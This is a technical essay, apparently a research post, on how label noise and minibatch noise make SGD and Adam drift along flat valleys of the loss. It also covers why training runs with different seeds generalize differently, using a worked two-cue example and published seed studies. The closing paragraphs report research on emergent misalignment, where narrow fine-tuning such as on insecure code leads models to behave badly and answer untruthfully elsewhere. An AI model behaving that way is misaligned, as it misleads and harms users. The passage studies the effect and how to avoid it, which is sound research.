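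Noise-driven drift plays little part in this theory because of its assumptions. For SGD, Wen and colleagues assume that the river is a straight line and that the noise acts only across it. They also assume that the third derivatives of the loss are small, so the curvature changes too little along the river to cause much drift.

One can put it back by letting the curvature vary. Suppose the loss is ½κ(s)z² − gs, where g is the downhill slope along the floor. With label noise of variance c, the average movement along the floor per step is

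ηg − ¼η²cκ′(s)

The first term is the ordinary gradient and the second is the drift. They are equal when the slope g is ¼ηcκ′, which is 0.00025 for η = 0.1, c = 0.01 and κ′ = 1. At a slope of 0.01, the gradient is 40 times stronger than the drift. Lowering the learning rate weakens the drift relative to the gradient, so drift matters most at the peak learning rate, in places where the floor is almost level.

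The loss curve of a real run gives a rough comparison between the drift and the ordinary gradient. Under label noise, SGD drifts as if it were running gradient descent on the extra loss caused by noise shaking the weights. Most of that extra loss disappears when the learning rate decays at the end of training. If the training loss drops by 0.05 during the decay, the drift was acting on a term worth about 0.05, while the ordinary gradient was acting on all the loss the model could still remove by learning. This comparison is only approximate for Adam, whose drift follows a different measure of sharpness.

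A real valley floor probably has many dimensions. Wen and colleagues suggest extending the river to several dimensions but leave the analysis for future work. In such a valley, the gradient has a single direction at each point, and the other directions along the floor are level, at least locally. Drift could act in those directions without competition from the gradient. This only requires some directions to be much flatter than the others, and the loss need not be at its minimum. The existing theorems about drift on a manifold do not cover this case.

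### Whether the noise persists

Wen and colleagues tested their picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate on 25 billion tokens and computed the loss at points on the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss was lower in the middle of the line than at either end. They then restarted from the 20-billion-token checkpoint, lowered the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens and repeated the measurement. The loss now fell smoothly from that checkpoint to the new final one.

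The valley between the first pair of checkpoints suggests that a constant learning rate keeps the weights on the valley's sides long after the fast early phase of training. Persistent noise would do this, but large steps can also make the weights bounce between steep walls without any noise. The test also covers only one small model and a single line between each pair of checkpoints.

Text is ambiguous, which is a better reason to expect persistent noise. Wen and colleagues study an artificial language in which each sentence gives a city and then the name of one of its residents. The distribution of names differs between cities, and the model has a separate weight for every combination of city and name. At the best solution, the trace of the Hessian for one city is 1 − ΣPⱼ², where Pⱼ is the probability of name j. This is zero if everyone in the city has the same name and ½ if the residents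 are split evenly between two names.

The gradient noise has the same total size as the curvature. If the model predicts the right probabilities and the next name is j, the gradient is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, and its average squared length is 1 − ΣPⱼ². In this model the noise and the curvature also match in every direction, which is the condition that defines label noise, with c = 1 for a single token. Li and colleagues note that the same proportionality can hold for cross-entropy with ordinary minibatches.

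A single pass over the data helps to maintain this noise, because each token is a fresh draw from the possible continuations, much as label noise is a fresh error at each step. A large model that sees the same text many times could memorize it, and the noise would fade as the loss fell towards zero. In this respect pretraining fits the theory of label noise better than CIFAR-10 training does, although pretraining's sloping floor fits it worse.

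Averaging still weakens the noise. With 4.2 million independent tokens per step, c would fall to about 0.00000024, which would make the drift of plain SGD extremely slow. Adam makes up for most of this slowdown as long as noise dominates its gradients. The artificial language has no drift, because its only level directions add a constant to all of a city's weights, which changes neither the predictions nor the curvature. Whether sharpness changes enough along the floor of a real language model's loss to cause noticeable drift would have to be measured.

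### How to measure drift directly

An experiment could test whether drift is still under way by starting from a checkpoint whose training loss has levelled off and continuing to train for a long time at a fixed learning rate. It would regularly record the sharpness and the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. If drift is still under way, both should keep changing while the training loss stays level. In pretraining the loss doesn't level off completely, so the experiment would need a way to tell drift from ordinary progress in reducing the loss.

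Continuing a run at two learning rates is one way to test whether drift or the ordinary gradient is changing the sharpness. If one copy trains at η = 0.1 for 10,000 steps, a second copy at η = 0.05 needs 40,000 steps to get equally far by drift, because S, which is proportional to η² times the number of steps, must match. If the ordinary gradient is responsible, the second copy needs only 20,000 steps, because the sum of the learning rates must match. In a normalized network with settled weight lengths, the effective learning rate is proportional to √(ηλ), so the second copy needs 20,000 steps for drift and about 14,000 for the gradient. Repeating the test with another batch size would help to separate noise from the effects of large steps.

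Several details affect the measurement:

- The high learning rate keeps the weights off the floor, so each measurement should follow a short trial run at a low rate, as in the experiment of Ren and colleagues. The main run then continues from the weights before the trial.
- The rise in loss under small Gaussian noise in the weights can again serve to estimate the trace.
- With Adam, the relevant measure is the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. One can estimate the diagonal by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s.
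- Test inputs should be ones on which equally good solutions can disagree. For the bracket models of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, that would be the share of badly nested strings that a model accepts.

Published experiments cover parts of this design. Gu and colleagues continued training image classifiers from checkpoints at constant learning rates, and Ren and colleagues ran trial decays. They measured test accuracy and test loss, but not sharpness or behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

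For large language models, Rofin and colleagues came close to the full test by measuring sharpness, which stayed flat in two models until the learning rate began to fall. But results from a single learning rate aren't enough to tell whether the drift had finished, was too slow to notice or balanced the sharpening from the ordinary gradient. Watts and colleagues did vary the learning rate, but in models of only 60 million weights. It is unclear whether anyone has published the full test on a large model.

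Outside researchers could measure the drift by continuing a training run several times from one checkpoint, with the data in different orders. The Olmo 3 family of open language models was released with its training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to the newsletter Interconnects (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Ai2 has already continued OLMo 2 7B three times from one checkpoint, on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders, while lowering the learning rate to zero, in order to average the resulting models. If the learning rate were held constant instead, researchers could estimate the branches' common direction from their average movement and the random part of the drift from the spread between them.

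The main obstacle is compute. Doubling the S of the 128,000-step pretraining run would take almost as many steps again, and nearly another 930 billion tokens at the same batch sizes. Smaller batches would reach the same S with far fewer tokens, because under Adam S depends on the number of steps, not the number of tokens. A million steps at η = 0.0003 with 131,072 tokens each would give an S of 0.09, eight times that of the original run, with about a seventh of the tokens. But smaller batches would also make the gradients noisier and move the weights further from the floor, so the drift in such a run might not match the drift in the original.

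## Whether runs with different seeds end at the same solution

Under pure label noise, the slow movement along the minimizer manifold is a deterministic flow, so the point where a run reaches the manifold determines the rest of its path. Two runs with different seeds end at the same solution if they arrive on the same connected piece of the manifold, the same flattest point attracts both, and they train long enough to reach it. In the regression model with coefficients u² − v², Li, Wang and Arora proved that the flow leads to the same coefficients from every starting point on the manifold. The hard part was proving that the flow doesn't stop at a worse resting point. For each such point, they constructed a quantity that only grows along the flow nearby but would have to equal minus infinity at the point itself, so the weights can't reach it.

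Other kinds of noise also move the weights along the manifold. These movements differ between runs, so even two runs that start from the same point drift apart. After a long time, their positions can follow the same distribution, but the runs won't be at the same point. If minibatch noise is the only noise, it fades once the network fits every example exactly, so each run stays near the point where it first reached the manifold.

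### One training example with two cues

Suppose a network outputs u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are input cues, and trains on a single example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and label 1. Let w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². An exact fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so the network can rely on either cue or on any mixture of the two. Its output on the input (1, 0) is w₁, which shows how much it relies on the first cue.

Let e be the error on the noisy label at some step. SGD multiplies u₁ by 1 − 2ηe and u₂ by 1 − 4ηe. To second order in η,

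- ln u₂ changes by −4ηe − 8η²e²;
- 2 ln u₁ changes by −4ηe − 4η²e².

The terms in e cancel in the difference, and the terms in e² do not. Since ln w = 2 ln u, each step changes ln(w₂/w₁²) by −8η²e². Near an exact fit e² averages about δ², where δ is the size of the label error. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, ln(w₂/w₁²) therefore falls by 0.000008 per step, which is also the rate that the general flow gives. (The correction for a finite learning rate makes it 2–4% faster.)

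The difference between seeds comes from their initial weights. The approach to the manifold takes only about a hundred steps, so w₂/w₁² barely changes on the way, and each run arrives with roughly the ratio it started with. In the table, one seed starts at w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 0.001 and arrives at about w₂ = 0.40. The other starts at w₁ = 0.08 with the same w₂ and arrives at about w₂ = 0.10.

| Steps after arrival | Output on (1, 0), first seed | Output on (1, 0), second seed | Gap |
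|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 125,000 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 250,000 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 625,000 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The drift is well under way after 125,000 steps, but the gap between the seeds is as wide as at the start because both outputs have risen by the same amount. Comparing only the spread across seeds at those two times would not show the movement. If the learning rate instead followed a cosine from 0.01 to zero over 625,000 steps, the outputs would end at 0.43 and 0.96, not 0.89 and 1.00.

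Noise that moved the weights along the set of exact fits would make runs with different seeds end at different solutions. The exact fits form an ellipse in the plane of u₁ and u₂, and the distance along it from the point that uses only the first cue to the point that uses only the second is about 1.35. If each weight's gradient also had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the resulting random walk would typically cover a distance of about 0.8 in 625,000 steps.

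### A shared solution need not be the intended one

The trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is 4w₁ + 16w₂, which equals 4 + 8w₂, so the flattest solution has w₂ = 0 and ignores the second cue. A cue of size x that supplies a given share of the output adds sharpness in proportion to x, so the drift leads to the cue with the smaller values, regardless of what the cue means. If someone recorded the second cue in units four times as large, its value would be 0.5 instead of 2, and the drift would lead to that cue instead. In both cases, runs with different seeds would end at the same solution, but in one case that solution would use the cue the designer did not intend.

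Adam changes the outcome again. Li, Wen and Lyu showed that its drift under label noise lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which here is 2√w₁ + 4√w₂. Among the exact fits, this sum is highest at w₁ = w₂ = ⅓ and falls towards both ends. So runs that arrive with w₁ above ⅓ drift to the first cue and runs below ⅓ drift to the second, provided that Adam's running averages change slowly compared with the settling across the valley. The two seeds in the table, which arrived at 0.20 and 0.80, would finish at 0 and 1, widening the gap between them from 0.60 to 1.

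### Crossing between basins

Runs on separate pieces of the manifold can both finish their drift and still differ, and they can only meet if noise carries one of them over a barrier. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimate the average time SGD takes to reach the lowest minimum as

exp(E/η)

where E depends on the heights of the barriers and the strength of the noise. Their test case is a surface over two dimensions with three minima in a row. A run starts near the middle one, and the lowest is on one side. The time does not depend mainly on the barrier between those two. Sometimes the run falls into the minimum on the far side first, which is deeper than the middle one, and the long climb out of it dominates the average. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², E is 2Δ/σ², where Δ is the height from the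 bottom of that trap to the top of the last barrier. They simulated 500 runs at each of several learning rates, and the times grew exponentially with 1/η at close to the predicted rate.

Crossing times depend on the learning rate far more strongly than drift times do. Halving the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.005 quadruples the drift time, but if E is 0.1, it raises the crossing time exp(E/η) from about 22,000 steps to about 485 million. Crossing is therefore plausible early in a run with a high learning rate and practically impossible later. This estimate assumes that noise acts in every direction at every point. At an exact fit, label noise acts only across the valley and minibatch noise vanishes, so a network that fits its data should be even less likely to leave a basin.

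### Runs that agree on ordinary tests and disagree elsewhere

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, 100 times with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. They suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that attract training equally.

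All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small output layer and the order of the data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that used grammar and those that mostly matched words lie in separate basins. If so, more drift would not bring them together. But such experiments usually look for a barrier on the straight line between two solutions, and a barrier there doesn't rule out a curved path of low loss. In the two-cue network, the solutions u₁ = 1 and u₁ = −1 (with u₂ = 0) are on the same ellipse, yet the loss halfway along the straight line between them is ½.

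*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treated such differences as a general problem for applied machine learning. According to Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the 2020 paper was one of the few to fine-tune models from different pretraining seeds, and the pretraining seed still mattered after fine-tuning.

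Yang and Park pretrained 278 copies of a small six-layer Transformer for 656,000 steps each on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The copies differed only in initial weights and data order, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each copy on a new task, computing angles between cities, using only cities from the same part of the world. On questions that mixed the Americas with the rest of the world, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 copies scored 0.30 or more, including two of the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss.

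The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models fourteen times each, only the models near the threshold of success varied much. They also combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the others. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights. In the two-cue network the initial weights determine the outcome, but here the randomness of training also contributed, either before the run reached a solution or by moving the weights afterwards.

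Runs can differ even when their outputs are similar. Yang and Park trained a poor model to imitate a good model's next-token predictions. This raised the agreement between the two models' top predictions from 0.81 to between 0.83 and 0.84, but the poor model's accuracy on the mixed questions after fine-tuning stayed at about 0.07. Training it to imitate the good model's internal activations raised that accuracy to 0.28, and to 0.27 in a second poor model. Tests on unfamiliar inputs may therefore understate how far apart two runs with different seeds have ended.

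*Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) gives the clearest example of two rules that fit the training data exactly equally well. Its models read a list of statements that assign values to items, then answer a query about one item's current value. In every training document, the current value appears once and the outdated one several times, so "take the latest value" and "take the rarest value" always give the same answer. Liao and Liang trained Transformers with 26 million weights under 25 data settings, with three seeds each, and all 75 models reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

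Researchers tested which rule a model used by rewriting test documents so that the outdated value appeared once and the correct one many times. They measured the share of cases in which this shifted the model's odds towards the outdated value, as the rarity rule predicts. In 13 of the 25 settings, this share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme setting, the shares for the three seeds were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. However, models trained with different seeds abandoned an early shortcut, copying the value at a fixed position, at about the same time.

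In other experiments, runs with different seeds fall into distinct groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The researchers also took 80 copies of a language model with half a billion weights, randomized the last layers, and retrained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. One group of copies answered almost no questions correctly, and another matched or beat random guessing. A model three times as large matched or beat random guessing with every seed.

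If label-noise drift in the two-cue network were unfinished, runs with different seeds would be spread over a range of mixtures of the two cues. Clusters would fit better with runs heading to a few separate solutions, as under Adam in that example or when there are separate basins. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a network can switch rules abruptly while its weights change smoothly. In the retraining experiment, the models also split into two groups by their loss on the questions, so they did not all fit equally well.

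### Whether longer training narrows the spread

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small Transformers far beyond the point where ordinary test accuracy stopped improving. One task was to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In every training sentence, such as "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary was also the main clause's auxiliary, so moving the first one and moving the main clause's gave the same correct answer. In "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is in the relative clause, so the only rule that works is moving the main clause's auxiliary, which follows the sentence's tree structure.

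When early stopping would have ended training, average accuracy on unambiguous sentences was below 40% in this task and below 50% in a similar one about verb tenses. After 300,000 steps, it was close to 90% and 80%, respectively. But longer training did not bring all seeds to the same solution. Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five depths, from two to ten layers. At intermediate depths, most seeds eventually passed 80% accuracy, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks.

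Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, repeated these tasks with 50 seeds and found that whether seeds agree depends largely on the training data. The question data from earlier work included a second task, copying statements, and Qin and colleagues varied the statements. When no statement had a clause in the middle, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", all 50 seeds failed to learn the tree rule. When every statement had one, the seeds strongly favoured the rule. With mixtures, such as 10% of statements without such a clause, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100% on unambiguous sentences, and other runs kept oscillating. Every run lasted 300,000 steps, and all seeds had the same accuracy on ordinary test sentences.

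Variety in the data had a similar effect. The models memorized when the copied statements had fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures, were unstable with 5 to 20, and reliably learned the tree rule with at least 50.

The table shows estimates of how much drift could occur in these runs. The formula for Adam from the previous section gives S/(2w²) time constants for weights of typical size w.

| Study | Steps | Learning rate | S | Time constants, weights of size 1 | Time constants, weights of size 0.02 |
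|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues | 300,000 | 0.0001 after warm-up | 0.0029 | 0.0015 | 3.7 |
| Qin and colleagues | 300,000 | 0.0001, linear decay | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.3 |
| Liao and Liang | 16,000 | 0.001, cosine | 0.006 | 0.003 | 7.5 |

The shortest runs allow the most drift, but the uncertainty about the weights is too large to say whether drift finished in any of them. Liao and Liang checked whether further training narrows the spread between seeds, and it didn't in the settings where the seeds differed most. If drift was moving the seeds towards a common solution, it was too slow to detect. The result would also fit drift under Adam towards different solutions, as in the two-cue network.

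Individual runs kept changing. In one, the measured preference switched from one rule to the other near step 12,000, thousands of steps after the model had learned the task and with no change in accuracy.

### Other causes of late change

Several processes other than drift can produce late change of this kind. Weight decay is the easiest to confuse with drift, because it too can move the weights along the manifold and bring seeds together. In the two-cue network, weight decay of strength λ multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, which raises ln(w₂/w₁²) by 2ηλ, while label noise lowers it by 8η²δ². The two effects balance at λ = 4ηδ², which is 0.0004 in the example. Above that value, every seed ends up relying on the second cue, because its input is larger and so it needs a smaller weight. This would take millions of steps at the common setting of 0.0005, but at 0.005 the weight decay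 is more than ten times as strong as the drift.

Weight decay also affects which rule networks learn in real experiments. In the bracket experiment from the first section, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the only models that judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol were one-layer networks trained without weight decay. All the one-layer networks with weight decay counted brackets. They suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the network learns to suppress it on familiar strings while weight decay removes it. More weight decay made runs with different seeds more consistent, but the favoured rule depended on depth. Networks with one or three layers favoured counting, and those with two favoured nesting.

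Liao and Liang also used strong weight decay. At their settings, it would shrink a weight to about 45% of its initial value by the end of training if no gradient counteracted it.

The ordinary gradient can keep changing the weights after accuracy levels off, because the cross-entropy loss continues to fall as a model becomes more confident. Murty and colleagues found that the weights of all their networks kept growing during training, whether or not the networks learned the tree rule. They tracked weight size and how closely the internal computation resembled a tree, but not sharpness, so the networks' late improvement could come from the gradient, weight decay, drift or a combination.

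The oscillations that Qin and colleagues saw are harder to attribute to drift. In some runs, accuracy on unambiguous sentences swung widely across checkpoints taken 2,000 steps apart. At the peak learning rate, 2,000 steps amount to about 2.5% of a time constant, even if the weights are as small as 0.02. Label-noise drift also moves steadily in one direction rather than oscillating. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the parts of the data that support each rule. When only one part was present, the models learned its rule immediately, without a late transition.

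More fine-tuning can also add unwanted behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with multiple seeds, and only two showed the effect consistently. In a second test, with medical data, stopping earlier avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Fine-tuning runs normally have far too small an S for noise-driven drift, so the ordinary gradient is the more likely cause.

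In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer one such fine-tuning run to a different solution by changing its learning schedule. No schedule produced a strong model that behaved better in general at a similar or lower training loss.
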